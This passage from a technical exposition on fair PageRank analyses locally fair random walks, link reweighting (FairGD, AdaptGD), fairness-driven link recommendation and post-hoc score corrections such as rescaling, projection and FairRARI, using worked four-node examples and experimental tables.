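A locally fair walk changes many scores that could stay the same if only the groups' total scores had to be fair. But it makes the personalised PageRank from every starting node fair, which no change to the restart vector can do. Tsioutsiouliklis and colleagues call this property universal personalised fairness and proved that only locally fair walks have it.

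### What the requirement asks

The restarts of a personalised walk put γ of the score on the starting node i, and therefore on i's group, whatever the links look like. Tsioutsiouliklis and colleagues set this part aside and apply the target to the remaining 1 − γ, which the walker distributes by moving from node to node. A walk is universally φ-fair if the red share from every starting node i is

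Q_R[i] = (1 − γ)φ if i is blue, and (1 − γ)φ + γ if i is red.

Without this allowance, no network with members of both groups could pass. Suppose Q_R were φ for every starting node. A walker starting at a blue node would get its red share only from its moves, which would give (1 − γ)φ, and this equals φ only if φ is 0. For a red starting node, the total would be (1 − γ)φ + γ, which equals φ only if φ is 1.

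In the four-node example, with φ = 0.25 and γ = 0.2, the moves should give the red group a score of 0.8 × 0.25 = 0.2 from every starting node.

| Walker restarts at | Ordinary walk: red share | Part from moves | Locally fair walk: red share | Part from moves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| r | 0.319 | 0.119 | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| h | 0.148 | 0.148 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| b1 or b2 | 0.119 | 0.119 | 0.2 | 0.2 |

An ordinary walk from the red leaf seems to favour the red group only because the walker keeps restarting at that leaf. The walker's moves give the red group 0.119, the same as the moves in a walk from a blue leaf.

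Setting γ aside removes only part of the starting node's score, because the walker also returns to that node by ordinary moves. With the neighbourhood version and restarts at the hub, the hub scores 0.5, of which 0.2 comes from restarts. A service would not suggest the hub to itself, and r has 0.2 of the other three nodes' combined score of 0.5, or 40%. So the red share of what a user sees can be far from φ even when the requirement holds exactly.

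### Why only locally fair walks qualify

According to the theorem, a walk is universally φ-fair if and only if it moves to a red node with probability φ from every node.

One direction is that a locally fair walk gives the red group its required share from every starting node i. The proof is the same as for the group total, with one change. The walk's moves still give the red group (1 − γ)φ, but every restart returns to i, so the restarts add γ only if i is red.

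For the other direction, suppose that the red shares are all as required, and let m[i] be the unknown probability that a walker at i moves to a red node next. The red shares of any walk satisfy the recursion

Q_R[i] = (1 − γ) Σⱼ P[i, j] Q_R[j], plus γ if i is red.

By assumption, each Q_R[j] on the right is (1 − γ)φ, plus γ if j is red. The sum averages these values over the walker's next node, which is red with probability m[i], so it equals (1 − γ)φ + γm[i].

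The left side is (1 − γ)φ, plus γ if i is red. That last γ also appears on the right, so it cancels and leaves

(1 − γ)φ = (1 − γ)[(1 − γ)φ + γm[i]].

Dividing both sides by 1 − γ gives φ = (1 − γ)φ + γm[i]. Subtracting (1 − γ)φ from both sides leaves γφ = γm[i], so m[i] = φ. Since i could be any node, the walk is locally fair. Tsioutsiouliklis and colleagues make the same argument in matrix form, multiplying the vector of red shares by the inverse of Q. They state that the equivalence also holds for targeted fairness, but omit the proof.

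By the theorem, universal fairness depends only on the transition matrix. FSPR keeps the original matrix, so it can't provide universal fairness. Changing the weights of existing links also fails unless every node already links to both groups, and the leaves in the example do not.

### The share for any set of interests

A user's interests often cover several nodes. The red share for a restart vector v is the average of the Q_R[i], weighted by v, so for a locally fair walk

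p(R) = (1 − γ)φ + γ v(R),

where v(R) is the probability that a restart lands on a red node. If v(R) = φ, the share is φ, which is the earlier result for the group total.

The restart probability v(R) is 1 for a user whose interests are all red and 0 for one whose interests are all blue, so under a locally fair walk their red shares differ by exactly γ in any network. In the books network, a locally fair walk with φ = 0.47 and γ = 0.15 would give a red share of 0.55 from a left-leaning book and 0.40 from a right-leaning one, instead of the estimated 0.86 and 0.13.

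This remaining difference is entirely in the scores of the nodes each user started from. Across all other nodes, both users get the same split between the groups, though their interests still influence which red and which blue nodes score highest. Raising γ widens the gap in the totals, but only by giving more score to the starting nodes.

A service that wants the total red score to be φ for every user can set the probability of moving to a red node to (φ − γ v(R))/(1 − γ) instead of φ. With φ = 0.5 and γ = 0.15, this probability is 0.59 for a user with only blue interests and 0.41 for one with only red interests. This doesn't contradict the theorem, because the service uses a different transition matrix for each mix of interests. The method works for every user only if φ lies between γ and 1 − γ.

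### What the requirement gains and costs

At each step of a locally fair walk, the next node is red with probability φ, regardless of where the walker is or has been. Communities therefore have no effect on the groups' shares. This property is most desirable when the groups' total scores look fair but their scores from individual starting nodes do not, as with the political books.

How much is lost by requiring the same split for every starting node depends on what the links mean and how they relate to the group. In the dblp network, Tsioutsiouliklis and colleagues found that most authors' personalised scores were already fair at the population share, so requiring that split for everyone conflicts little with the links. In the books network, only about 3% of links cross the political divide, but a target of 0.47 makes roughly half of the walker's moves cross it. Those moves mostly reach books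 that the reader's fellow customers did not buy, so they predict purchases poorly, though they are a reasonable way to broaden someone's reading.

*Graph Neural Network Surrogates of Fair Graph Filtering* measures the loss of relevance directly. One experiment used networks of scientific papers, high-school students and users of the social network Pokec. The walker restarted at 10%, 30% or 50% of a community's known members, and the experiment tested whether the remaining members scored above non-members. Another experiment gave random starting values to between 30% and 70% of the nodes in five networks, spread those values through each network, and measured how far each node's score moved, on average, from the ordinary result. The target was always the population share (a pRule of 1), and the figures below are for γ = 0.15.

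| Method | Finding members: AUC | Finding members: pRule | Random starts: average change in a node's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary personalised PageRank | 75.9 | 0.60 | 0% |
| Locally fair, proportional policy | 74.4 | 1.00 | 17.4% |
| Scale each group's final scores | 74.2 | 1.00 | 4.1% |
| Edit the starting values with a small neural network | 75.2 | 1.00 | 8.4% |

The locally fair walk lowered relevance by only 1.5 points of AUC, so the fear that recommendations would become useless seems exaggerated at this mild target. The walk also compared well with simply scaling the final scores.

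With random starts, the locally fair walk did worst of the methods in the table. The ordinary scores already had a pRule of 0.92, so little needed correcting, yet it changed the average node's score by 17%. Part of that change may come from the comparison, because the researchers subtracted the restart portion from the locally fair scores before measuring them.

The researchers explain that a walk that must be fair from every start must also guard against heavily biased starts that may never occur, so it changes the network's measure of closeness more than the actual starts require. They prefer to correct each set of starting values separately. That is a good argument when a service has a handful of fixed queries. With millions of users, correcting separately requires an optimisation for each user, and the neural method can take a few thousand PageRank runs to train, whereas a single locally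 fair matrix serves everybody.

Wang and colleagues argue from tests of the overall ranking that fairness at every step is too rigid. When they also required fair shares from each starting group, their own method's rank correlations on the MIND network dropped to between 0.76 and 0.82, about the same as for the locally fair walks. Much of the disruption therefore seems to come from requiring fairness across different starts, and it occurs even with a method that never adds a link.

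### From scores to recommendation lists

A fair share of the score does not guarantee a fair share of the places on the short list a user sees. For example, suppose a dblp author has ten co-authors, all men, and the target share for women is 0.17. The locally fair walk sends each co-author 0.083 of the author's score and spreads the remaining 0.17 over about 2,200 women, who get roughly 0.00008 each. Women as a group receive exactly the target share, but these jumps hardly move any individual woman up the author's list.

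Another approach applies the fairness rule to the recommended list and leaves the walk unchanged. *Private Recommender Systems* (2021) describes PrivateRank, which lets users build their own fair recommender on top of a service that doesn't offer one. It treats the service's suggestions as links between items and ranks the items by personalised PageRank. It then fills a list of K places with at least τ items from each group, tracking the places left and the items already taken from each group. In *User-Side Realization* (2024), a thesis that covers the same method, τ can range from 0 to K divided by the number of groups.

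With ten places and two groups, τ = 0 leaves the ranking as it is, and τ = 5 splits the list equally. With τ = 3, someone browsing a left-leaning book would see at least three right-leaning ones, chosen by their scores in the unmodified walk. For a list of suggestions, this is a more direct guarantee than universal fairness, and it preserves the original measure of closeness. It does not help systems that use the scores themselves, such as a classifier.

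### Graph neural networks

Some graph neural networks, such as APPNP, also use personalised PageRank. In APPNP, an ordinary neural network first turns each node's attributes into a vector without using the links. As in personalised PageRank, each node then repeatedly updates its vector to (1 − γ) times what arrives along its links plus γ times its own starting vector. Each node ends up with a blend of the nodes' starting vectors, weighted by a symmetric version of its personalised PageRank.

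This carries the imbalance between red and blue nodes into the model's predictions. If the first stage gave every red node the value 1 and every blue node 0, and these values spread by the ordinary matrix P, node i would end with exactly Q_R[i]. A locally fair matrix would reduce the difference between the final values of red and blue nodes to γ, but not to zero.

Kariotakis and Konar (2026), in *FairProp*, make the group averages equal. After every round of spreading, they add to each node's vector the overall average minus the average of the node's group. They prove that the rounds converge to the smoothest set of vectors with equal group averages. A single correction at the end would also make the averages equal, but in a simple case they analyse, almost all of the loss in accuracy would then fall on the minority.

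The experiments compared FairProp with plain APPNP over 20 runs. For classification, the gap in the table is the difference between groups in the rate of positive predictions. For link prediction, it is the difference between the average probabilities the model gives to same-group pairs and to mixed pairs. All figures are percentages or percentage points.

| Task and network | APPNP accuracy or AUC | FairProp accuracy or AUC | APPNP gap | FairProp gap |
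|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classification, Credit | 80.9 | 80.8 | 3.5 | 0.4 |
| Classification, Recidivism | 67.1 | 66.8 | 18.4 | 3.5 |
| Classification, Pokec-z | 67.6 | 67.2 | 5.2 | 0.7 |
| Classification, Pokec-n | 67.7 | 67.3 | 6.6 | 0.2 |
| Link prediction, Cora | 90.8 | 89.7 | 3.1 | 0.3 |
| Link prediction, Citeseer | 88.5 | 87.5 | 1.4 | 0.2 |
| Link prediction, Pubmed | 95.7 | 94.2 | 8.1 | 0.3 |

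Classification accuracy fell by at most 0.4 points, and link-prediction AUC by at most 1.5. If the aim is parity between groups in a model's predictions, these results suggest that equal averages are enough, without the stricter requirement on every node's walk. But equal averages have the same weakness as a fair PageRank total, because individual nodes can still draw almost entirely on their own group.

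The loss of accuracy is not always small. When the task was to predict a number on the German Credit network, FairProp cut the gap between the groups' average predictions from 0.089 to exactly zero but raised the average error by 19%. On the two Pokec networks, it closed the gap with almost no extra error. FairWalk left gaps of 0.055 and 0.100 on the same networks and more than doubled the error, probably because it doesn't use the users' attributes.

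## Reweighting and adding links

Locally fair walks can meet any target, but only if the walker may jump between unlinked nodes. A platform can instead make existing links more or less prominent, or suggest new ones. Wang and colleagues developed a method for reweighting links. Tsioutsiouliklis, Pitoura and colleagues (2022), in *Link Recommendations for PageRank Fairness*, worked out which new links help a group most.

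### A loss for missed targets

Wang and colleagues keep the links, the restart probability and the restart vector, and look for a new transition matrix P̂. Suppose the nodes form K groups and group k has the target φₖ. The fairness loss is

L = (1/K) Σₖ (p(k) − φₖ)²,

where p(k) is group k's share of the PageRank that P̂ produces. Kariotakis and Konar use the same formula for their fairness violation. In the four-node example with φ = 0.25, ordinary PageRank has a loss of 0.074², or about 0.0055.

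P̂ must be zero wherever P is zero, so the walker gains no new moves. It may also be zero where P is not, which in effect deletes a link. The exception to the rule against new moves is dead ends, whose rows Wang and colleagues fill with the restart vector. The definition allows the method to change those entries too.

### Which shares are within reach

Restarts alone give group k a share of γ v(k), where v(k) is the probability that a restart lands in the group. All other moves together make up 1 − γ of the total. So, whatever the link weights,

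γ v(k) ≤ p(k) ≤ 1 − γ + γ v(k).

With γ = 0.15 and uniform restarts, a group with less than a third of the nodes cannot reach a target PageRank share of 0.9.

The range of red shares possible in a given network can be much narrower than these bounds. In the four-node example, the bounds are 0.05 and 0.85. But only the hub has a choice of next step, and if it sends the walker to r with probability q, the red share is 0.05 + 0.378q, which is at most 0.428. A target of 0.25 requires q = 9/17, or about 0.529, as in the earlier calculation for FairWalk.

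Fercoq, Akian and colleagues (2010), in *Ergodic Control and Polyhedral approaches to PageRank Optimization*, showed how to find the exact limit for any network. They studied a webmaster who sets the prominence of links to maximise the total PageRank of a site, which is the same problem with a website in place of the red group. Let M[i] be the highest red share that any choice of weights can give a walk that restarts at node i. Then

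M[i] = (1 − γ) × (the largest M[j] among the nodes j that i links to), plus γ if i is red.

Repeated substitution solves this, and the limit for uniform restarts is the average of M over all nodes. In the example, M is 0.444 for the hub, 0.556 for r and 0.356 for each blue leaf, so the average over all nodes is 0.428. Fercoq and colleagues prove that the computation takes only about log n times as long as PageRank, and they tested their methods on about 400,000 web pages from New Zealand universities.

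The formula also shows that, at the limit, each node puts all its weight on its single best neighbour, so the blue leaves lose their only incoming link. Targets close to the limit require removing a large part of the network.

### Why the loss is not convex

Wang and colleagues prove that the loss is not convex in P̂ with an example of three nodes that all link to one another. Node a is blue, and b and c are red. Under one set of weights, the walker moves from a to b, from b to a, and from c to b. Under another, it moves from a to c, from c to a, and from b to c. With γ = 0.2, a's share is 0.452 in both cases. Averaging the two sets gives every link a weight of 1/2 and reduces a's share to 1/3. For a blue target of 0.452, the loss is zero under each original set but 0.014 under their average, which can't happen with a convex function.

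For this reason Wang and colleagues promise only a local minimum, a solution that no small change improves. That turns out to be enough. Fercoq and colleagues describe the walk by the traffic on each link, f[i, j] = p[i] P̂[i, j], instead of by its weights. A node's score is the sum of its outgoing traffic, and the PageRank equation becomes

Σⱼ f[i, j] = (1 − γ) Σⱼ f[j, i] + γ v[i],

which is linear in f. The group shares are also linear in f, so the fairness loss is convex in f. In the three-node network, averaging the traffic instead of the weights leaves a's share at 0.452.

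Uniform restarts give every node a positive score, so link weights and link traffic correspond one to one. If no small change in the weights lowers the loss, no small change in the traffic does either. Because the loss is convex in the traffic, no large change lowers it, so every local minimum is the best solution the network allows. If the method misses an achievable target, the cause is the computation, such as stopping too early.

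### FairGD

Wang and colleagues minimise the loss by projected gradient descent, in an algorithm they call FairGD. The gradient says how the loss responds to a small change in each weight:

∂L/∂P̂[i, j] = [2(1 − γ)/(Kγ)] × p[i] × Σₖ (p(k) − φₖ) Qₖ[j],

where Qₖ[j] is group k's share of node j's personalised PageRank. The effect of a link from i to j depends on how often the walker is at i and on where walks from j spend their time. In the four-node example, shifting weight at the hub from a blue leaf to r raises the red share at a rate of (0.8/0.2) × 0.472 × (0.319 − 0.119) = 0.378, the slope found above.

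Each round has four steps:

1. Compute PageRank with the current weights, and each group's distance from its target.
2. Compute Qₖ for every group from the first 50 terms of its series, which keeps the relative error below 0.0003 for γ = 0.15.
3. Change every weight by the gradient times a learning rate, in the direction that lowers the loss.
4. Replace each node's weights with the nearest ones that are not negative and sum to 1. This subtracts the same amount from every weight and sets to zero any that would fall below it.

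The rounds stop when the loss no longer changes. Each round takes about as much computation as one PageRank run plus one for each group. Wang and colleagues describe the computation as proportional to n², but in a sparse network each run only has to pass over the links.

The proof of convergence holds only for small learning rates. The largest rate it covers shrinks as the network grows, and is about 0.000003 for the Twitter network of 18,470 nodes. The experiments tried rates from 0.0001 to 10,000, so the proof covers none of them on any but the smallest network. The limit is very conservative. In the four-node example, a single step with a rate of about 5.3 reaches exactly 0.25, while the proof allows a rate of at most 0.014. But too large a rate can keep the method from converging, which is one way it can miss a reachable target.

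### Limiting the change to each link

A platform may not want to silence some of a user's contacts to meet a group target, so the restricted version of the problem keeps every new weight between (1 − δ)P[i, j] − ε and (1 + δ)P[i, j] + ε. Wang and colleagues tested δ = 0.1 and δ = 0.5, both with ε = 0.1.

In the four-node example with δ = 0.1, the hub's weight on r can rise from 0.333 to at most 0.467, and the red share only reaches 0.226, below the target of 0.25. With δ = 0.5, the weight can rise to 0.6, which is more than the 0.529 needed to reach the target.

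These limits protect only users with few contacts. If a node has 20 links, each has a weight of 0.05, so with ε = 0.1 the method can delete any of them or triple its weight. The average blog in the experiments has about 16 outgoing links. The published pseudocode also measures the limits from the current round's weights instead of the original ones, so if the code does the same, changes can build up beyond δ and ε.

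### Fair shares from each group's starting point

The groups' total PageRank scores can look fair even when walks that start in each group mostly stay there, as in the books network. AdaptGD, a variant of FairGD, addresses this with a group-adapted loss. It runs PageRank once for each of the K groups, with restarts spread evenly over that group's members, and averages the K fairness losses. Each group's target score is the same in every run.

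This is weaker than universal personalised fairness, because it constrains only the average over starting nodes in each group. It is stricter in one respect, because it counts the score that comes from restarts. A walk that always restarts at red nodes gives them at least γ of the score, so with γ = 0.15 the loss can't be zero for a red target of 0.1.

Minimizing the group-adapted loss can move the overall share away from its target. In the four-node example with φ = 0.25, the loss is lowest when the walker moves from the hub to r with probability 0.415.

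| Weight from h to r | Red share, restarts at r | Red share, restarts at blue nodes | Red share, uniform restarts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.333 (original) | 0.319 | 0.128 | 0.176 |
| 0.415 (lowest group-adapted loss) | 0.348 | 0.160 | 0.207 |
| 0.529 (lowest fairness loss) | 0.388 | 0.204 | 0.250 |

In the loss, the single red starting node counts as much as the three blue ones combined, and putting more weight on r makes the walks from r even more one-sided. The traffic argument doesn't help here either, because each starting node has its own traffic and all of them must share one set of weights. AdaptGD may therefore stop at a solution that isn't the best.

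### Experiments on five networks

| Network | Nodes | Links | Groups | Original shares |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Books | 105 | 882 | 3, by political leaning | 0.42, 0.10, 0.48 |
| Blogs | 1,224 | 19,025 | 2, by political leaning | 0.48, 0.52 |
| MIND (news articles) | 2,269 | 11,345 | 2, by topic | 0.26, 0.74 |
| Twitter | 18,470 | 48,365 | 2, by political leaning | 0.42, 0.58 |
| Slashdot | 82,168 | 948,464 | 4, from a partitioning algorithm | 0.30, 0.36, 0.17, 0.17 |

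Wang and colleagues varied the first group's target from 0.1 to 0.9 and split the rest equally among the other groups. They compared their methods with the neighbourhood and uniform versions of locally fair PageRank on the two-group networks, and with FairWalk and CrossWalk on all five networks. They changed FairWalk and CrossWalk so that the walker picks groups in proportion to the targets. The original shares for the blogs are uncertain, because other researchers found that left-leaning blogs hold only 0.25 to 0.33 of the score.

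FairGD had the lowest fairness loss on Books and Slashdot. On Twitter, it came closer to the targets than FairWalk and CrossWalk, and on Blogs, FairGD and its restricted versions had 8 of the 10 best results. On MIND, every method came close to the targets, but the restricted versions did worse for targets above 0.5. The loss grew as the target moved away from the group's original share, as the limits on reachable shares suggest. Some targets were impossible to reach. The first Slashdot group has a quarter of the nodes, so no weights could give it a share above 0.8875.

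Wang and colleagues measure the size of the intervention by dividing the change in the transition matrix by the original matrix, with each measured as the square root of the sum of its squared entries. In the four-node example with φ = 0.25, FairGD changes the matrix by 13% and the neighbourhood version of locally fair PageRank by 34%. On the real networks, FairGD also usually made much smaller changes than the locally fair methods. FairWalk changed the matrix about as little as FairGD on Twitter and sometimes less on Books, though it ended further from the targets.

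Another test used Spearman's rank correlation to compare the order of each node's outgoing weights before and after reweighting. The table gives the averages for φ = 0.5.

| Method | Books | Blogs | MIND |
|---|---|---|---|
| FairWalk | 0.989 | 0.997 | 0.999 |
| FairGD | 0.965 | 0.995 | about 1 |
| AdaptGD | 0.862 | 0.988 | 0.998 |
| Locally fair, neighbourhood version | not tested | 0.486 | 0.842 |
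| Locally fair, uniform policy | not tested | 0.157 | 0.298 |

These figures probably reflect new links more than reordered ones. In an unweighted graph, all of a node's links start out equal, so there is no order to preserve. The correlation then mostly measures whether unlinked nodes stay unlinked, which the first three methods guarantee by design.

AdaptGD had the lowest group-adapted loss on every network except Twitter, where the locally fair methods did better. Only about 2% of Twitter links connect the two groups, and many accounts have no link to the other group that AdaptGD could strengthen.

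The side effects are visible in the smallest test, which used Zachary's karate club, a network of friendships among 34 people who later split into two clubs of 17. Wang and colleagues set a target share of 0.1 for a group that originally held 0.52. FairGD came closest, ahead of AdaptGD and the locally fair methods, which give 0.16 under uniform restarts, but it did so by removing a large proportion of the links within that group. The restricted versions deleted fewer links and ended further from the target. A method can therefore remove links between friends even if it leaves the list of possible links unchanged.

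These results are hard to reconcile with those of Kariotakis and Konar. In their tests, the two optimisation methods, FairGD and AdaptGD, missed the targets by as much as FairWalk and CrossWalk on every two-group network except the blogs. Those networks included Twitter, where Wang and colleagues saw clear differences between the methods. The two findings can't both be right under the same settings. The methods would produce identical values if the reweighted matrices never entered the final PageRank calculation, or if every optimisation stopped at its starting point. According to both papers, reweighting does not guarantee that a target is met, and the limit of 0.428 in the four-node example shows that a better algorithm could not change that.

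### The effect of one new link

A new link gives the walker somewhere else to go, so it can push a share past the limit for the existing network. Suppose that node x has d outgoing links and gains one to node y. Tsioutsiouliklis and colleagues prove that the red share changes by exactly

p[x] × c (Q_R[y] − A) / (d + 1 − c (Q[y, x] − C)), with c = (1 − γ)/γ.

A is the average of Q_R over the nodes that x already links to, and C is the average of their personalised scores for x. The new link changes only one row of the transition matrix, so the proof uses a standard formula to update the inverse matrix in Q.

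In the four-node example, adding a link from b1 to r raises the red share to 0.233. The score of b1 is 0.176, d is 1, and its only neighbour is the hub. The numerator is 4 × (0.319 − 0.148) = 0.681 and the denominator is 2 − 4 × (0.119 − 0.148) = 2.119, so the increase is 0.176 × 0.681/2.119 = 0.057.

The denominator is always positive, so a new link raises the red share if and only if Q_R[y] is greater than A. A link to a blue node can therefore raise the red share if that node leads mostly to red ones, and a link to a red node can lower it if x's existing neighbours lead to red nodes even more often. If x has no outgoing links, A and C become averages over all nodes and the denominator starts from 1 instead of d + 1, because the first link replaces the random jump entirely.

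A new link from x to y raises the red share most when x has a high score and few outgoing links, because a large part of x's score then flows through the link, and when y's personalised PageRank has a high red share. It also helps if y already links back to x, because the walker then returns to x sooner and can use the new link again. If the link raises the red share for walks starting at one node, it does so for walks starting at any node with a path to x.

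Tsioutsiouliklis and colleagues also derived a formula for removing a link and used it to rate all existing links in five networks. The strongest predictor of a link's value to the red group was the difference between the red shares of its two ends. Its correlation with the value was 0.96 for the books network and 0.70 for dblp, but only 0.26 for blogs and 0.22 for Twitter. The source's score p[x] and degree d hardly correlated with the value. This is consistent with the formula, in which they determine the size of the effect but not its sign. Central sources have both the most helpful links and the most harmful ones.

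### Recommending links

To find the best new link for a user x, the algorithm needs Q_R[y] and Q[y, x] for every candidate y. Finding each of these two lists with absorbing walks takes about as much computation as one PageRank run, and the algorithm then uses the formula to score all candidates. To recommend several links, it adds them one at a time, each time choosing the link with the largest additional gain. It can reuse the same two lists throughout by using a version of the formula for sets of links.

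Other researchers have solved related problems exactly. Csáji, Jungers and Blondel (2009) showed in *PageRank Optimization by Edge Selection* that the subset of optional links that most raises one node's PageRank can be found in polynomial time, although d optional links allow 2ᵈ combinations. Fercoq and colleagues extended this to the total score of a set of nodes. The problem becomes NP-hard if some pairs of links exclude each other. The greedy algorithm handles one user at a time and has no guarantee for the whole network.

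Tsioutsiouliklis and colleagues picked 10% of the nodes at random and gave each of them ten new links over ten rounds. Existing recommenders, including node2vec and FairWalk, barely changed the red share. With links chosen by the fairness algorithm, the plotted red share rose by roughly 0.1 on four of the five networks. In dblp with newcomers as the protected group, it rose from 0.06 to roughly 0.14, although newcomers are only 8% of the nodes. The algorithm maximises the red share and has no target, so it exceeded the group's share of the population on every network but the blogs. A service that wanted a particular share would have to stop partway, and it might not reach that share exactly because a single link can move the red share past it. In the four-node example, linking the two blue leaves to r one at a time raises the red share from 0.176 to 0.233 and then to 0.283, so a target of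 0.25 is missed.

The formula also suggests that the recommendations would be repetitive, because Q_R[y] does not depend on who receives the suggestion, and in a large network the other terms vary little with y. Most users would therefore see the same few accounts, those most deeply embedded in the red group.

### Suggestions that people refuse

The plotted gains assume that everyone accepts every suggestion. Real acceptance rates were not available, so Tsioutsiouliklis and colleagues estimated them with a classifier trained on node2vec vectors. They built a second version of the algorithm that multiplies each link's gain by this estimate. The table shows the average estimate for the links each method recommended.

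| Method | Books | Blogs | dblp, women | dblp, newcomers | Twitter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| node2vec | 0.53 | 0.78 | 0.88 | 0.82 | 0.74 |
| Random links | 0.43 | 0.35 | 0.41 | 0.42 | 0.37 |
| Largest gain | 0.47 | 0.30 | 0.43 | 0.43 | 0.54 |
| Largest gain × acceptance | 0.49 | 0.68 | 0.67 | 0.53 | 0.57 |

Links chosen by gain alone have only a slightly higher estimated acceptance rate than random links, and on the blogs the rate is lower. Taking acceptance into account more than doubles the estimated rate on the blogs and lowers the red share only slightly, so this approach would probably achieve more in practice. The estimates are useful for comparing methods but not as actual rates, since people are very unlikely to accept 41% of co-authors chosen at random from a list of 16,501. The classifier also learned from the existing network, so it tends to rate links between groups as unlikely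 even where people might welcome them.

Another variant targets each user's personalised PageRank by recommending links to whichever group receives too small a share of that user's scores, usually the group the user does not belong to. This brought the distributions of Q_R for red and blue nodes closer together on all five networks. It also raised the total red share where the red group was small, because most users who received suggestions there were blue.

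### Feed weights and link suggestions

A platform can change feed weights on its own, but people have to accept a suggested link. In the four-node example, reweighting would give r 53% of the hub's feed instead of 33%. If each blue leaf received a suggestion to follow r and accepted it with probability 0.3, the expected red share would be only 0.209.

But reweighting is also uncertain, because P̂ describes where a walker goes, and users may scroll past posts that the feed promotes. The new weights also affect only scores that use them, so anyone who runs ordinary PageRank on the list of who follows whom will get the old shares. An accepted link changes the network for every later computation, which is why Tsioutsiouliklis and colleagues describe their approach as making the network itself fairer.

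The two methods also work together. If b1 accepts the link to r, reweighting can raise the red share to at most 0.45 instead of 0.428. To reach a share of exactly 0.25, the hub's weight on r must then rise from 0.333 to only 0.393 instead of 0.529.

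## Adjusting the scores themselves

Correcting the scores after the walk has finished can meet any target exactly, whereas changing link weights or recommending links can miss it. Correction methods differ in how they divide the gain among the red nodes and the loss among the blue ones.

### Multiplying each group's scores

The simplest correction multiplies every red score by φ/p(R) and every blue score by (1 − φ)/(1 − p(R)). In the four-node example with φ = 0.25, the factors are 1.42 and 0.91. The red leaf rises from 0.176 to 0.25, the hub falls from 0.472 to 0.430, and each blue leaf falls from 0.176 to 0.160.

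With more than two groups, rescaling multiplies each group's scores by the group's target share divided by its current share. Within a group, the order of the nodes and the ratios between their scores stay the same, and no positive score drops to zero. Rescaling fails only when a group's total score is zero, which can happen in personalised PageRank if the walker never reaches the group.

Rescaling is also the smallest possible change by one common measure, the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence of the new scores x from the original scores p,

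KL = Σ x[i] ln(x[i]/p[i]).

This sum splits into a part that depends only on the group totals and a part that depends on how the proportions within each group have changed. The target fixes the first part, and rescaling makes the second part zero. In the example, the divergence is 0.0172.

In 2021, Krasanakis and colleagues replaced their earlier measure with KL divergence. The earlier measure divided all scores by the highest one before comparing them, so a few very high scores could dominate the comparison. KL divergence compares the two distributions as a whole, so such scores influence it less.

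### The smallest squared change

Tsioutsiouliklis and colleagues define utility loss as the sum of squared differences instead, which leads to a different correction. If two red nodes must gain 0.04 between them, gains of 0.01 and 0.03 add 0.0010 to the loss, while two gains of 0.02 add only 0.0008. Equal gains always add the least loss, so the best correction adds the same amount to every red node and subtracts the same amount from every blue one. This is called a projection because it finds the point nearest to the original scores among all the scores that meet the target.

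In the example, the red leaf must gain 0.074, so each of the three blue nodes loses 0.025. The hub ends at 0.448 and each blue leaf at 0.151. FSPR and the optimised locally fair policy reached the same scores at this target.

A blue node may have less than the amount that it should lose. Its score then stops at zero, and the remaining blue nodes share the rest of the loss. The corrected blue scores are therefore

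x[i] = max(0, p[i] − λ),

where λ is the number that makes the blue scores sum to 1 − φ. In the example, the blue leaves reach zero at φ ≈ 0.704, and beyond that the hub holds the whole blue share. With uniform restarts every node starts with at least γ/n, so no score reaches zero while λ is below γ/n.

Tsioutsiouliklis and colleagues use the projection only as a benchmark, and its loss is the lower bound in the earlier comparisons. Their procedure subtracts an equal amount from every blue node's score until the lowest score reaches zero, then continues with the remaining blue nodes.

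This procedure finds the nearest scores, although Kariotakis and Konar write that it is not guaranteed to. At the end, every blue node above zero has lost the same total λ, and every node at zero started with no more than λ, as the formula requires.

Total variation, the measure that Kariotakis and Konar prefer, is the same for rescaling and projection. It is half the sum of the absolute changes, or the amount of score moved. Any correction that only raises red scores and only lowers blue ones has a total variation of exactly |φ − p(R)|, the minimum possible. In the example, both corrections have a total variation of 0.074, but the squared loss of rescaling is 6% above the minimum.

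### Who gains within a group

Rescaling and projection differ most when scores are very unequal. In dblp, women originally hold 0.16 of the total PageRank. To raise their share to 0.3, projection gives each of the roughly 2,200 women an extra 0.00006, which is close to the average score in the network. A woman with half the average score gains about 165%, while one with twenty times the average gains 4%. Rescaling raises both by 88%.

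Projection therefore narrows relative differences within the protected group and widens them within the other group. The least-linked men lose the largest share of their scores and are the first to reach zero. Rescaling preserves the hierarchy within each group, so most of the extra score goes to women who already rank high. Both methods can meet the same target for the group's total score, so the target gives no basis for choosing between them.

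*Graph Neural Network Surrogates of Fair Graph Filtering* argues against adjusting finished scores at all, because such a correction can change each node's score separately and so lose the information that the walk gathered from the links. It also warns that raising many low-scoring members of a group by a small amount can destroy the order within the group.

This is a good objection to corrections that can change each score freely, but it is weaker against these two because neither can rank a node above another in its group that originally scored higher. However, projection compresses the differences between red nodes and erases the order among blue nodes whose scores reach zero.

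### FairRARI

Kariotakis and Konar presented FairRARI at the International Conference on Machine Learning in 2026. It moves the correction inside the PageRank computation. Each round has two steps:

1. Take one ordinary PageRank step from the current scores x to get new scores y.
2. Replace y with the nearest scores that meet the targets.

The rounds continue until the scores stop changing. Since every round ends with a projection, the group totals are exact whenever the algorithm stops.

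In the example with φ = 0.25, every node starts with a score of 0.25. The first PageRank step gives the hub 0.65 and each leaf 0.117. The projection then sets r's score to 0.25 and takes 0.044 from each blue node, which leaves the hub with 0.606 and each blue leaf with 0.072. The hub's score is 0.353 after the second round and 0.533 after the third. It eventually settles at 0.458, and each blue leaf settles at 0.146.

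The hub keeps more than it does under a single projection (0.448) because r passes its extra score to the hub in the next step. According to Kariotakis and Konar, the main advantage of FairRARI is that it spreads the effect of the correction along the links, which a single projection ignores.

### Computing the projection

The projection treats each group k separately, finding the number λ for which the scores max(0, y[i] − λ) add up to φₖ. This sum falls as λ rises, so the algorithm can find λ by bisection, which repeatedly halves an interval known to contain it.

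The interval starts at the lowest score in the group minus φₖ/n, where n is the size of the group and the sum is at least φₖ. It ends at the highest score, where the sum is zero. If the sum at the midpoint is less than φₖ, λ lies in the lower half, and otherwise in the upper half.

For the projection of the original blue scores in the example, the target sum is 0.75 and the interval runs from −0.074 to 0.472. The first midpoint, 0.199, gives a sum of 0.273, which is too small. The next midpoints are 0.063, −0.006 and 0.028, with sums of 0.637, 0.841 and 0.739, and the process converges to 0.0247.

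Each halving takes one pass over the group's nodes, and twenty halvings shrink the interval by a factor of about a million. The work therefore grows in proportion to the number of nodes, and a round takes little more computation than an ordinary PageRank step. The groups' calculations are independent, so a computer can run them in parallel.

### Group totals, minimum scores, or both

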